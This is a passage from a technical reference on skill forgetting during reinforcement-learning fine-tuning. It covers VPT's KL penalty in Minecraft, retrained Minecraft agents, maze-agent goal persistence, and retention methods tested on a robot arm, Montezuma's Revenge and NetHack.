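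The penalty still applies only in situations the agent reaches. At the crafting table, it directly maintains the small chance of making a pickaxe. Until the agent reaches a furnace, the penalty can protect smelting only indirectly, by limiting how far the shared weights move while the agent trains elsewhere. The frozen copy keeps its smelting ability, so if the agent's own has faded by the time it reaches a furnace, the penalty immediately starts pulling the agent back towards the copy's behaviour, before smelting has earned any reward.

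### The decay schedule

Baker and colleagues found that a high coefficient stopped the agent from properly optimising the reward, while a low one failed to protect the pretrained skills. They therefore started high and multiplied the coefficient by 0.9995 after each iteration. It halves about every 1,390 iterations, and over the roughly 4,000 iterations of the run it falls from 0.2 to

0.2 × 0.9995⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.027

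They reasoned that the agent most needs protection against forgetting early in training, when most of its skills have not yet earned a reward, and that it should later be free to depart from human behaviour wherever this increases the reward. They describe the schedule as guaranteeing that the policy can eventually maximise the reward. Strictly, that guarantee would require the coefficient to reach zero, but the remaining penalty is small.

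The forward-KL version of the two-action equation gives a sense of how small. Take a habit that the pretrained policy performs 95% of the time and that now costs 1 unit of reward. It settles at a probability of 0.19 when β is 0.2 and at 0.026 when β is 0.027. The decay therefore helps the agent drop harmful habits, but not ones that cost nothing. (As before, the figures depend on the scale of the rewards.)

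### Results

Baker and colleagues compared four runs:

| Starting policy | Extra term | Reward per episode | Furthest progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Entropy bonus, 0.01 | Almost none | Occasional sticks, from breaking leaves |
| Foundation model | KL penalty, from 0.2 | About 13 | Iron ore and furnaces |
| Early-game model | KL penalty, from 0.2 | About 25 | Diamond pickaxe |
| Early-game model | None | At most about 4 | Crafting table |

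The 4 in the last row is the sum of the maximum rewards for logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, the only items the agent learned to obtain. The reward table allows at most 1 for each.

The best run made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players with the same goal managed 57%, 15% and 12%, so the agent trailed them only on the diamond pickaxe.

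In the run that started from the foundation model, the agent learned to build furnaces but not to use them. Baker and colleagues think its initial probability of smelting was too low, even when it had all the materials. A KL penalty helps little with a skill that the reference policy almost never uses.

The choice of early-game data for the second phase also mattered. In preliminary experiments, Baker and colleagues compared the early-game model with one that had imitated contractors building a simple house. The house-building model started out more skilled, since it could already make stone tools, and its reward rose faster. The early-game model overtook it after about 800,000 episodes and was also more likely to smelt iron. The house-building contractors had been told to use only basic materials and wooden or stone tools, and imitating them may have weakened the model's latent ability to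 smelt before reinforcement learning began. If so, the KL penalty could not have restored that ability, because the reference policy had lost it too.

The run without a KL penalty stopped progressing after about 100,000 episodes, or 7% of the full length. At that point, the coefficient in the run with the penalty was still about 0.17. The unpenalised agent learned to collect four items reliably, the same four that the early-game model could already obtain before reinforcement learning. Baker and colleagues infer that while reward was strengthening these skills, the agent lost the ones that came next, such as making a wooden pickaxe.

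This run had no entropy bonus either, so drift towards randomness cannot explain the loss of skills. Training stalled even though the run kept the other KL term in phasic policy gradient, which holds the policy close to a recent version of itself while the value estimates train.

### How strong the evidence is

Baker and colleagues ran each treatment only once because the experiments took so much compute. One ran for six days on 80 GPUs and more than 56,000 CPUs. They argue that deep learning results tend to vary little between runs. That argument is weaker for reinforcement learning on a sparse reward, where luck partly determines whether an agent ever finds the next item. Still, a gap between 4 and 25 is large, and the run without a penalty was the best of a sweep over five learning rates.

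The learning rate is a more serious problem for the comparison because it differed along with the KL penalty. The runs with a penalty used 2 × 10⁻⁵, while the run without one used 3 × 10⁻⁶, almost seven times lower. The lower rate hurts the unpenalised run by slowing new learning, but it should also help by slowing forgetting. Slow learning alone does not explain the result well, because a run that was only learning slowly would have kept improving over the remaining 1.3 million episodes.

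The agent without a penalty was trained at a lower learning rate because, at the standard rate, it did not even learn to collect logs. The early-game model could already do this, and logs earned a reward immediately, so a delayed reward cannot explain the failure. Baker and colleagues suspect that the penalty also prevents overly large changes to the policy, especially early on, when the value estimates are still untrained and the advantages that depend on them are unreliable. As a related precaution, they set the initial weights of the new value function to zero in all runs that started from a pretrained model, because random weights seemed to cause destructive updates.

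The KL penalty thus has at least two effects, stabilising training and preserving unused skills, and the experiment does not show how much of the benefit comes from each. It also does not test the decision to replace the entropy bonus, since no run combined a pretrained model with an entropy bonus. Baker and colleagues add in the NeurIPS version of the paper that they tried only one reinforcement learning algorithm.

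Baker and colleagues inferred forgetting from stalled progress and did not measure it, so they call it only the "likely" cause of the stall. The agent may still have been able to make a pickaxe but had settled into collecting logs and rarely tried. A direct test would give the trained agent and the early-game model a crafting table, planks and sticks, and compare how often each makes a pickaxe. Later experiments in NetHack, another game, measured lost skills directly.

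The results also do not show what happened to behaviour unrelated to diamonds, such as picking flowers, because the reported measures cover only items on the path to the pickaxe. *GROOT* (2023), which introduced a Minecraft agent that follows instructions given as video clips, describes the diamond-trained VPT agent as having lost most abilities outside that path. Attempts to retrain the agent for other goals provide more detailed evidence.

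### Later Minecraft agents

Other researchers have since adopted the KL penalty, and some of their results address weaknesses in the original comparison. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) retrained a VPT model on shorter tasks, updating only the value estimate and small modules added to the network. The penalty's coefficient started at 0.1 and was multiplied by 0.999 each iteration. The penalty was important even though most of the original weights were frozen, evidently because a small trainable part can still change the whole network's behaviour.

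Cai, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents*, used the same KL coefficient, decay factor and number of iterations as VPT, but with reverse KL. Their agent learned to approach, break, use or hunt a target marked in an image from another viewpoint. Over about 100,000 generated tasks, average success rose from 7% to 28%. Success at archery rose from less than 1% in the imitation-trained model to 28%, so reinforcement learning can improve a skill that the model rarely showed beforehand.

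Cai and colleagues also trained an agent without the penalty at the same learning rate, which removes the main confound in the VPT comparison. The agent's performance fluctuated and then collapsed late in training. This confirms that the penalty matters even when learning rates are equal. But the skills were all earning rewards, so the late collapse looks more like instability than the loss of a skill the agent had not yet reached.

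They also checked for forgetting more directly. Their network has two extra outputs, which estimate whether the target is visible and where it is. Neither output was trained during reinforcement learning, yet with the KL penalty their errors on the original data rose only slightly. But preserving a skill did not guarantee that the agent would use it. Cai and colleagues suggest that the pretrained model may have been able to block attacks with a shield or climb by placing blocks underneath itself, but the trained agent rarely did either when it needed to, because nothing in training had encouraged it.

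*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind agent that practises inside the predictions of a network trained to model how the game responds to actions. Each practice run starts from a moment in a recording of human play, and half of the recordings in the mix show a player completing one of the tasks. The agent can therefore practise at a furnace from the beginning of training, without first learning every step that leads there. Reinforcement learning updated only the final layers that output actions and values, with a reverse KL penalty of 0.3 towards a frozen copy of the imitation-trained policy. Because reward and the KL penalty both apply to late skills throughout training, the agent does not have to retain those skills through a long period without use. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long episodes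 and found diamonds in 0.7%, without any practice in the real game.

Mirror, an agent described in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), keeps its knowledge of what to do in a network that trial-and-error training does not change. This network is a video model, trained on recordings of people playing, that generates the next few frames of a successful attempt. A second network works out which keys and mouse movements would produce those frames. Only the second network learns from practice, and it does so without any reward, by training on a stored record of what it did and what happened next. If the agent cannot yet smelt, the video model still generates frames that show how, no matter how long the earlier steps took to learn.

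After 140 hours of play, Mirror made an iron pickaxe in 15.6% of hour-long episodes but never obtained diamonds. A version that learned the controls from recorded human actions instead of practice found diamonds in 5.5% of episodes. Ryu and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the video model. An agent with imperfect control gets into situations that human players rarely do, and the model was trained on only a few hours of play at each of the later stages, so it often fails to show a way out. Practice does not change the video model, so the agent can neither forget the plan nor improve it through experience.

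## Minecraft retrained for new goals: old behaviour that stayed

The diamond experiments concerned skills an agent would need later. A smaller project retrained VPT agents for goals that made some of their old behaviour useless: surviving while exploring, making an iron sword, and collecting items. The survival agent improved, the sword agent made no meaningful progress, and the collecting agent gathered items but did not learn to eat or shelter. The write-up describes these results mostly in words, without success rates, so they are better for suggesting explanations than for choosing between them.

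The project used VPT's reinforcement learning algorithm with a KL penalty towards the policy from the previous training phase. This reference changes at each phase boundary, unlike VPT's, which stayed frozen throughout. If one phase damages a skill, the next phase's reference has the same damage. But an unrewarded habit can persist through many phases. In the two-action equation, such a habit keeps exactly the same probability as in the reference if there is no entropy bonus. With an entropy coefficient α = 0.01 and a KL coefficient β = 0.2, a habit that starts at a probability of 0.95 would still be at 0.91 after five phases.

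### Survival and exploration

The survival agent started from the policy trained to make diamond pickaxes. Its new rewards were:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Staying alive | 0.0002 per step |
| Entering a new patch of ground, 4 blocks by 4 | 2 |
| Discovering a new biome, such as a desert | 100 |
| Taking damage | −2 per point |
| Dying | −300 |

Staying alive for a whole game day of 24,000 steps earns 4.8, less than the reward for three new patches, so the agent earns most of its reward by exploring. A death cancels out the reward for 150 patches. Rewards are frequent because the agent reaches a new patch every few blocks as it walks across unfamiliar ground.

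Night is more dangerous because monsters appear and the agent sees less. An agent that dies at night restarts by day, so it gets little practice at the part of the task it is worst at. For example, if it starts each attempt at dawn and dies 2,000 steps after nightfall, only 13% of its experience is at night, although night takes up 42% of the game's day-night cycle. The researchers therefore started 70% of attempts at night, which also meant that the KL penalty applied to more night-time behaviour.

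VPT's diamond training probably did little to prepare the agent for this. Those episodes lasted 12,000 steps and night begins at step 13,000, so an episode that began in the morning ended before dark.

After retraining, the agent moved through new terrain and avoided monsters better than the diamond-trained policy, and it behaved differently by day and by night. The write-up does not compare runs with and without the night-time starts or the KL penalty, so it does not show whether either one caused the improvement.

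### The iron sword and the item collection

For the iron sword, the researchers divided training into five phases, each rewarding different materials needed for the sword. They made the rewards larger than VPT's to override existing behaviour. Every phase also penalised the agent 50 for dying and 0.1 for each step. An agent that could not find the materials would therefore lose as much by staying alive for 25 seconds as by dying. The step penalty was also the same for every action, so it did not indicate which actions lead to a sword.

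The researchers varied the KL coefficient, the learning rate and another setting over several orders of magnitude. In every case the agent either kept its original policy or deteriorated into random wandering.

Each phase may have involved very little training. The write-up gives 10,000 steps per phase in ten parallel copies of the game. If that is the total rather than the episode length, each phase had 83 minutes of play, compared with VPT's 230,000 hours. It is also unclear which model the training started from. The write-up describes it in one place as VPT's early-game model, which learned only by imitation, and in another as a model trained for diamond pickaxes. This matters because the diamond agent made iron pickaxes in most episodes, while the early-game model rarely or never made even a wooden one.

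The collecting agent started from the diamond-trained policy. It earned 1 point for common items such as dirt and cobblestone, 5 for coal, iron ore and planks, and 25 for rarer materials. The researchers wanted to see whether it would learn to survive without a survival reward, since dying would stop it from collecting. It gathered both common and rare materials but consistently died from hunger or night-time attacks.

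We can learn little about irrelevant behaviour from this last result, because mining and gathering still earned rewards. The agent failed to add a new behaviour, eating, which earns no immediate reward and helps only much later. The agent must also find food first, which it had little reason to do in the diamond task.

### An inherited goal, or no reason to change

The researchers suggest that the sword agent contained a mesa-optimiser, a learned system that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. On this account, the agent acquired a goal during its original training, such as acting like a human player, and kept pursuing it despite the new rewards.

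The old behaviour has three simpler explanations that don't involve an inner goal. First, nothing in the new reward opposed most of the old behaviour, so the reward produced no gradient to remove it. Second, the KL penalty preserved it. Third, the agent may almost never have sampled the new behaviour, leaving no success to reinforce. The researchers acknowledge that the agent was very unlikely to stumble on the necessary steps by chance.

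Together these explanations account for both outcomes of the sword experiment. When reward gives almost no gradient, a strong KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference, which looks like stubbornness, while a weak one lets noise and interference move the policy, which looks like random wandering. The inner-goal explanation fits the wandering less well, because an agent still pursuing its old goal should have remained competent at it.

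Different experiments would separate the explanations:

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| No reward against the old behaviour | Add a small cost for one old habit | The habit fades at the same β |
| The KL penalty preserves it | Lower β only, in a run with frequent rewards | The habit fades where it conflicts with reward |
| The new behaviour is too rare | Start some attempts with iron and sticks at a crafting table | The agent learns to make swords |
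| The agent pursues an inherited goal | Block the usual route to the old goal and open an unfamiliar one | The agent finds and takes the new route |

The last experiment has to distinguish a goal from a habit, because a fixed sequence of actions can look purposeful in familiar surroundings. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows how to do part of this. In one of its tasks, a simulated mouse may learn to go to the corner of a maze instead of to the cheese. The researchers put the cheese elsewhere and score the mouse with a reward for reaching the corner, which is never used in training. They also check that the mouse is competent in mazes where the cheese is in the corner. The equivalent for the sword agent would be to score it by VPT's diamond rewards. Low scores on both swords and diamonds would suggest that the agent had lost competence rather than kept an old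 goal. Even a high diamond score would not show that the agent searches for ways to get diamonds, so the blocked route is also needed.

### Maze agents that keep an old preference

Controlled experiments show that a learned preference can outlast the reward that created it. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze, then retrained many of them to reach a different one. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. They then tested the agents on 276 pairs of objects, putting both objects in the maze and recording which one the agent reached first.

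An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still preferred blue objects and diamonds much more strongly than an agent trained only on red crosses did. The same pattern held across the 96 agents trained in two stages. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature but left the preference for the new feature weaker. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to value red more, but valued the cross shape much less than an agent trained on red crosses from the start.

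Brown and Young explain this with a small model. Each feature has a learned value, and the value v of an object is roughly the sum of its features' values. If the only object in the maze is the goal, and p is the probability that the agent goes to it, training changes the feature values in proportion to

(1 − αv) · p(1 − p) · φ

where φ lists the goal's features. This is the two-action equation with a reward advantage of 1 and no KL penalty. The factor φ means that training changes only the features of the current goal. Training ends when v = 1/α, whatever the values of the other features.

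The following values come from a simplified version in which α = 0.1, all features are equally easy to learn and every value starts at zero:

| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 7.5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

In the last row, red already contributes 5 when the second stage begins, so the two features share the other 5 needed. A red diamond is then worth 12.5 and a red cross 10. If offered both, this simplified agent would choose the red diamond, its old goal, 92% of the time, even though it reliably reaches the new goal when that is the only object present.

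In the model, retraining can remove the old preference if the old object appears in the maze. The update then gains a term that lowers the value of the object's features in proportion to how often the agent still goes to it. The old behaviour must therefore be possible during retraining and must reduce the agent's reward.

The full model, which lets some features be learned faster than others, predicted the agents' choices much better than a version that considered only the last stage of training. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so which goals an agent had trained on mattered much more than their order. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, with one network design and one algorithm. Still, the results weaken the case for an inner optimiser in Minecraft, because a model of ordinary gradient updates accounts for much of the pattern of coherent, goal-like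 preferences that persisted in these agents.

Old behaviour persists less easily when the new reward opposes it. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models an agent that chooses between completing a task and following a rule, based on how often each has earned a reward. If the agent remembers everything, a rule learned from 1,000 examples takes about ten times as much task-only training to reverse as one learned from 100. An agent with limited memory loses the rule more easily. The paper's experiments with small neural networks also suggest that retaining past experience helps preserve the rule.

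A behaviour that has disappeared may also return. According to *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments* (2025), animals suppress a response that no longer earns a reward instead of unlearning it, and they resume it quickly once the reward comes back. A test for leftover habits should therefore briefly restore the old reward, as well as count how often the habit appears without it.

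### When old behaviour helps and when it hinders

Old behaviour can speed up learning on a new task (positive transfer) or slow it down (negative transfer). In 2021, Wołczyk, Zając and colleagues, in *Continual World*, measured both on simulated robot-arm tasks such as closing a window or pushing an object around a wall. They compared the average success rate during training, A, with the average for an agent that learned the same task from scratch, A₀:

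Forward transfer = (A − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

For example, if the averages are 0.7 and 0.6, forward transfer is 0.25. A negative value means the agent would have done better starting from scratch.

The experiments covered all 100 ordered pairs of ten tasks, including each task followed by itself. Few pairs showed negative transfer, and it was small when it occurred. Transfer depended more on the second task than on the first, so some tasks benefited from almost any earlier training.

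A year later, in *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Wołczyk, Zając and colleagues examined separately the things an agent carried over between tasks. Their algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), has an actor network that chooses actions and a critic network that estimates their value. SAC normally begins each task with 10,000 random actions, which they could replace with actions from the old policy. They counted transfer as positive or negative only when the confidence interval excluded zero.

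| Carried over from the first task | Average forward transfer | Pairs helped | Pairs harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | 0.06 | 30 | 5 |
| Critic | 0.20 | 54 | 5 |
| Old policy for early exploration | 0.09 | 28 | 9 |
| All three | 0.35 | 70 | 1 |

The exploration result partly supports VPT's decision to replace random exploration with a pull towards a trained policy. On average, old behaviour provided better early experience than random actions, but it slowed learning for nine pairs. The critic's larger contribution also suggests that a KL penalty, which acts on the policy, fails to protect much of what is worth keeping. However, the critic must remain free to change, since transfer was negative for every pair when the researchers froze all but its last layer.

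Later experiments found much worse cases. In *Reset & Distill*, Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2024) trained agents to sweep an object into a hole and then to push another object around a wall. Both SAC and PPO learn the pushing task almost perfectly from scratch, but both failed at it completely after the sweeping task. Training did not penalise the agents for leaving their old policy, and it could change all their weights, so measures to protect old behaviour cannot explain the failure.

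A general loss of the ability to learn does not fully explain this either, because the same agents did much better on a third task, closing a window, and four methods designed to restore that ability did not solve the problem. Across 780 two-task runs, Ahn and colleagues found that negative transfer depended on the tasks, their order and the algorithm, and that PPO generally suffered more than SAC. Their remedy is to learn each new task with a freshly initialised network, then train a second network to imitate both the new policy and stored examples of the old ones.

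The sword agent may also have failed because its starting weights were a poor place from which to learn the new task, whatever the KL coefficient. A control run to test this could start from VPT's foundation model, before the narrower training. That would be a better control than starting from random weights, because an agent that starts from random weights learns almost nothing in Minecraft.

Past training can also affect later learning even when its effects aren't visible in behaviour. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) compares two copies of a language model that differed only in whether their earlier rewards depended on their answers. The copy whose rewards had depended on its answers learned a new task faster, even when both copies trained on answers written in advance.

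### Different goals in the same situation

Sometimes no single policy can both keep the old behaviour and learn the new one. In *Same State, Different Task*, Kessler, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to hold a pendulum at +90° in one task and at −90° in the other. The agent could not tell from its observations which task it was doing. A single policy trained with replay of stored experience from both tasks learned to hold the pendulum at 0°, which was wrong for both.

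Kessler and colleagues solved this by giving the network a separate output layer for each task, with the earlier layers shared. At test time, the agent uses its rewards to work out which output layer to use. On a set of five maze tasks, the median success rate was 0.59 with this method and 0.85 when the researchers told the agent which task it was on. An agent with one output layer and replay scored 0.01.

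The retrained Minecraft agents face a similar conflict if their input does not include their goal. A forest at dusk looks the same whether the agent is rewarded for finding diamonds or for surviving. A KL penalty towards the diamond policy therefore opposes the survival reward wherever the two goals require different actions, and an intermediate β produces a compromise. Telling the agent its current goal would let it keep both behaviours.

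### Does similarity between tasks matter?

The evidence does not support a simple rule that similar tasks cause less forgetting. In *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis posted online in August 2026, Graham (2023) trained agents to find short routes through a network of paths, then trained each agent on an altered network before returning it to the first. Over 100 trials at each of three levels of complexity, Graham found no statistically significant effect of similarity alone on forgetting.

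The design limits what can be concluded from this null result. The agents used a lookup table instead of a neural network, which rules out interference from shared weights. Graham also measured forgetting as the absolute change in the number of steps to the goal, so an improvement counts as forgetting. The similarity measure used the positions and areas of map regions, which only indirectly reflect whether the best route has changed.

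Graham cites two studies of neural networks, from 2020 and 2021, which found the most forgetting when tasks were moderately similar. A plausible reason is that such tasks use the same features of the input but require different responses, so training on one changes the weights that the other depends on. Very different tasks would interfere less because they use different features, and very similar tasks would interfere less because they require the same response.

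The compatibility of particular skills may matter more than overall similarity. In *SPIRE* (2026), a robot-control system learned a new task faster if it had already learned either of two compatible skills, but not if it had learned an incompatible one. It also kept its first skill through later training, with a drop of at most about 8% in any of 24 runs.

The variety of tasks within each phase matters too. Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, used a grid world in which agents combine objects to make a target object, much as players do in Minecraft. The agents trained on ten sets of tasks in turn. With 256 combinations of map and recipe structure per set, success after training on each set rose from 0.69 on the first to 0.94 on the tenth. With 65,536 combinations, the agents started each new set at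 about the level they had reached on the last one, but success on the tenth reached only 0.81. Their success on the first set rose from 0.77 to 0.93 without further practice on it. Replay, separate output layers and a larger network did not remove the plateau on new tasks. Seth and colleagues suggest that later training improved what all the sets had in common but hindered learning what was specific to each new one.

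## NetHack, Montezuma's Revenge and a robot arm: forgetting what is not yet reached

In the Minecraft diamond experiments, Baker and colleagues inferred forgetting from stalled progress. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues measured it directly in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024). They took policies that could already handle the later parts of a task, trained them on the whole task, and kept testing them on the later parts. The policies usually lost these skills before they reached the parts of the task that required them. Penalising departures from the old behaviour prevented much of the loss, but only when the penalty applied in the right situations.

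### Close and far states

Wołczyk and colleagues divide the situations in a task into close and far states. Close states are those the agent meets from the start of training, such as the first level of a game. Far states are those it can reach only after making progress on the close ones. Interference from training on close states can ruin behaviour in far states while the agent gets no practice there.

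This can happen in two ways. One is a state coverage gap, where the earlier training covered only states far from the start of the new task. For example, a robot knows how to pick up and move an object, but the object is now in a closed drawer and the robot has never opened one. While it learns to open the drawer, it forgets how to handle the object.

In an imperfect cloning gap, the earlier training covered the whole task, but the policy is a slightly flawed copy of a competent one, and its small errors compound. Suppose reaching the far states takes 50 correct moves. An expert that gets each move right with probability 0.999 reaches them in 95% of attempts, while a copy with probability 0.95 reaches them in only 8%. The copy therefore trains almost entirely on close states. Wołczyk and colleagues list policies that imitate fixed datasets, such as VPT, as likely cases.

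An agent with only two parameters, w and b, illustrates the mechanism. It walks right along a line to fetch an apple, then left to carry it home, and earns 1 for each step in the correct direction and −1 for each step in the wrong one. Its only observation is −c on the way out and c on the way back. The log-odds of stepping right are b − cw on the way out and b + cw on the way back. The agent starts with parameters trained only on the way back.

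An update on the way out that raises b by 1 also lowers w by c. This raises the log-odds of stepping right by 1 + c² on the way out and by 1 − c² on the way back, where the agent should step left. With c = 0.5, the log-odds on the way back move in the wrong direction by 0.6 for every 1 gained on the way out. Suppose the earlier training began with both parameters at zero and ended with the agent stepping left on the way back with probability 0.95. By the time it steps right on the way out with probability 0.95, its probability of stepping left on the way back has dropped to 0.53. In the experiments, smaller values of c caused more forgetting. A more distant apple also caused more forgetting, because a longer walk delays the first practice at returning.

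### Four ways to retain a skill

Wołczyk and colleagues tested four existing methods, all of which act on the policy and leave the value estimate free to change.

Kickstarting is the kind of penalty that VPT used, forward KL towards a frozen copy of the old policy in the states that the current policy visits:

L_KS = average over states visited by π of KL(π_ref ‖ π)

Behavioural cloning on stored states uses the same divergence in different places. Before training begins, the researchers save a set of states from the earlier training. Every update then includes some of these states, whether or not the agent can currently reach them:

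L_BC = average over stored states of KL(π_ref ‖ π)

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights instead of changes to behaviour:

L_EWC = Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_ref,i)²

Here θ_ref,i is the old value of weight i, and F_i measures how strongly that weight affects the old policy's action probabilities. F_i is the average squared gradient of the log-probability with respect to weight i, which is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix. In the shared-weight example from the start of this reference, an agent swings its tool at a tree with probability 0.88. At the tree, F is 0.105 for the shared weight and zero for the furnace weight, so EWC encourages the agent to learn about furnaces by changing the furnace weight, which doesn't affect its behaviour at trees.

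For small changes, EWC approximates a KL penalty on the old states, but it penalises each weight's change separately. Lowering the shared weight by 2 and raising the tree weight by 2 would leave behaviour at the tree unchanged, yet EWC penalises both changes.

Episodic memory keeps old experience in the replay buffer, the store of past attempts from which some algorithms learn. In the robot experiments, 10,000 old samples permanently filled a tenth of the buffer. On-policy algorithms such as PPO have no replay buffer, so Wołczyk and colleagues did not use episodic memory in the two games.

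### The robot arm

The simulated robot had to complete four stages in one episode: hammer in a nail, push an object to a target, pull a peg out of a wall, and push an object around a wall. Wołczyk and colleagues first trained it on the last two stages until it always succeeded. They then trained it on the whole sequence with SAC, repeating each experiment at least 20 times.

With cloning on stored states, the robot completed all four stages 80% of the time. Episodic memory came second and EWC third. Fine-tuning without a retention method did almost the same as training from scratch, even though the fine-tuned policy could already do half the task at the start.

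The network had a separate output layer for each stage and was given the current stage. Such layers protected Kessler and colleagues' maze agents, but here interference through the earlier, shared layers was enough to destroy the old skills.

Wołczyk and colleagues also measured how likely the fine-tuned policy was to take the old policy's actions at the wall. After 100,000 steps it still gave some of the correct actions a high probability, but its success rate was already zero. By 500,000 steps the probabilities had collapsed along all the old trajectories. These probabilities did not return to their original values when the robot relearned the stage, so it had found a different solution.

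The more new stages came before the familiar ones, the less the earlier training helped. The table gives forward transfer on pushing the object around the wall (0 means no gain over starting from scratch):

| New stages before the familiar ones | Plain fine-tuning | EWC | Cloning on stored states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

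The confidence intervals for plain fine-tuning all include zero.

When the familiar stages came first in the sequence, the retention methods lost their advantage, and plain fine-tuning did as well or slightly better. The VPT results left open whether a penalty protects unused skills or just stabilises training. This control suggests that it protects unused skills, because a general stabilising effect should have helped in either order.

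Larger networks did not reliably prevent forgetting. In one test, forgetting occurred even when the new stages were copies of the old ones with a constant added to every observation. A constant of 0.01 caused no forgetting, 0.1 caused some, and 1 caused total forgetting. Protecting the skills took little storage. With only 100 stored samples, the robot still performed well in the end, though its performance dropped more at first.

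Later work studies vision-language-action models, which control robots from camera images and written instructions. *SAMBAR* (2026) reports that such a model forgets little if it has practised many tasks beforehand, but a great deal if it has practised only 32. Its method weights protection by importance, somewhat as EWC does. Without the weighting, the model retained old tasks well but learned new ones inefficiently. In *Dream to Remember* (2026), a baseline method called DiWA lost 36 to 53 percentage points of success relative to the original policy on five tasks, including opening a drawer and moving a slider. Adding rehearsal cut the loss to between 10 and 22 points.

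### Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge is a 1984 video game in which the player crosses rooms full of traps and enemies, with very few rewards. Wołczyk and colleagues trained an agent on the part of the game from Room 7 onwards, then had it play from Room 1. The algorithm was PPO with an added bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations.

During training they repeatedly placed the agent in Room 7 and counted an attempt as successful if the agent collected a coin or an item or left by a new exit. Under plain fine-tuning, success fell considerably. It began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent started reaching Room 7 by itself, but never returned to its original level. With EWC or cloning on stored states, success stayed close to the old policy's level.

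The overall scores fit this explanation. The agent with cloning began to outscore the plain one only at around 20 million steps, when the preserved skill became useful. EWC also sped up learning, but its score levelled off below that of plain fine-tuning. Cloning gave a higher score in all three repeats with other starting rooms, although in one of them, Room 14, it did not prevent the initial drop in success.

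Some of what the agent had learned survived plain fine-tuning. It left Room 1 quickly even though it had never seen that room. By contrast, an agent trained from scratch spent a long time in the first two rooms. Later in training, however, the plainly fine-tuned agent explored fewer rooms than the one with cloning.

### NetHack

NetHack is a text-based dungeon game with more than 50 levels, which are generated anew for each game. The pretrained policy had learned from 115 billion steps of play to imitate AutoAscend, a hand-written program that was the best NetHack bot at the time. The policy scored just over 5,000 points but rarely left the first level, although AutoAscend went deeper. This is an imperfect cloning gap, in which the close states are those on the first level.

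Wołczyk and colleagues then trained the policy to increase its score, using a version of PPO. They played 1,000 games with the final version of each run:

| Training | Average score | Average dungeon level |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 776 | 1.06 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 647 | 1.02 |
| EWC | 3,976 | 1.41 |
| Cloning on stored states | 7,610 | 1.70 |
| Kickstarting | 10,588 | 2.66 |

Kickstarting doubled the previous best score for a neural network playing NetHack as a human monk. With plain fine-tuning, the policy lost nearly everything it had learned. An untrained value estimate probably didn't cause this loss, because Wołczyk and colleagues trained only the value estimate for 500 million steps before changing the policy.

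They also loaded 200 games that AutoAscend had saved when it first reached level 4, and measured how many points each agent could add. Kickstarting and cloning consistently improved performance from these saves, while EWC improved it only temporarily.

The comparison is flawed because the runs may have differed in their entropy bonus. Wołczyk and colleagues switched it off in the runs with a retention method, as VPT's developers had done, but their settings otherwise list a coefficient of 0.001. The bonus may therefore have constantly pushed the plain run, but not the others, towards random actions. A bonus that small seems unlikely to explain a fall from 5,000 points to 647, but it could have contributed to the loss of skills that earn no reward.

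Score is also a questionable measure of progress. *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* (2026) points out that weak monsters keep appearing on every level, so an agent can stay near the entrance and collect points indefinitely. The kickstarted agent did more than that, going deepest and seeing the most new ground, but its average depth of 2.66 covers only a tiny part of the game.

### Why the choice of states matters

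Kickstarting performed best in NetHack but failed completely in Montezuma's Revenge and on the robot arm, and Wołczyk and colleagues omitted those two results from their charts. Cloning on stored states, which uses the same divergence, worked in all three environments.

The two-action equation shows why a better coefficient would not have rescued kickstarting. Consider a close state where success requires an action that the old policy takes only 5% of the time, and a far state where the old policy takes the right action 95% of the time. Let the right action in the close state have a reward advantage of 1, and let training there lower the log-odds of the right action in the far state by 0.01 per update through interference. With a learning rate of 1 and no entropy bonus, the probability of the right action changes as follows:

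| Penalty | In the close state | In the far state, before the agent reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Kickstarting, β = 1 | Settles at 0.22 | Falls to 0.5 in about 290 updates |
| Kickstarting, β = 0.2 | Settles at 0.81 | Falls to 0.5 in about 290 updates |
| Cloning on stored states, β = 1 | Approaches 1 | Settles at 0.94 |
| Cloning on stored states, β = 0.2 | Approaches 1 | Settles at 0.90 |

Kickstarting holds the agent to the old policy in the one place where the old policy is wrong and does nothing where it is right. A lower β reduces the harm in the close state but gives no protection in the far one. (The calculation assumes that every update includes the far state among the stored ones.)

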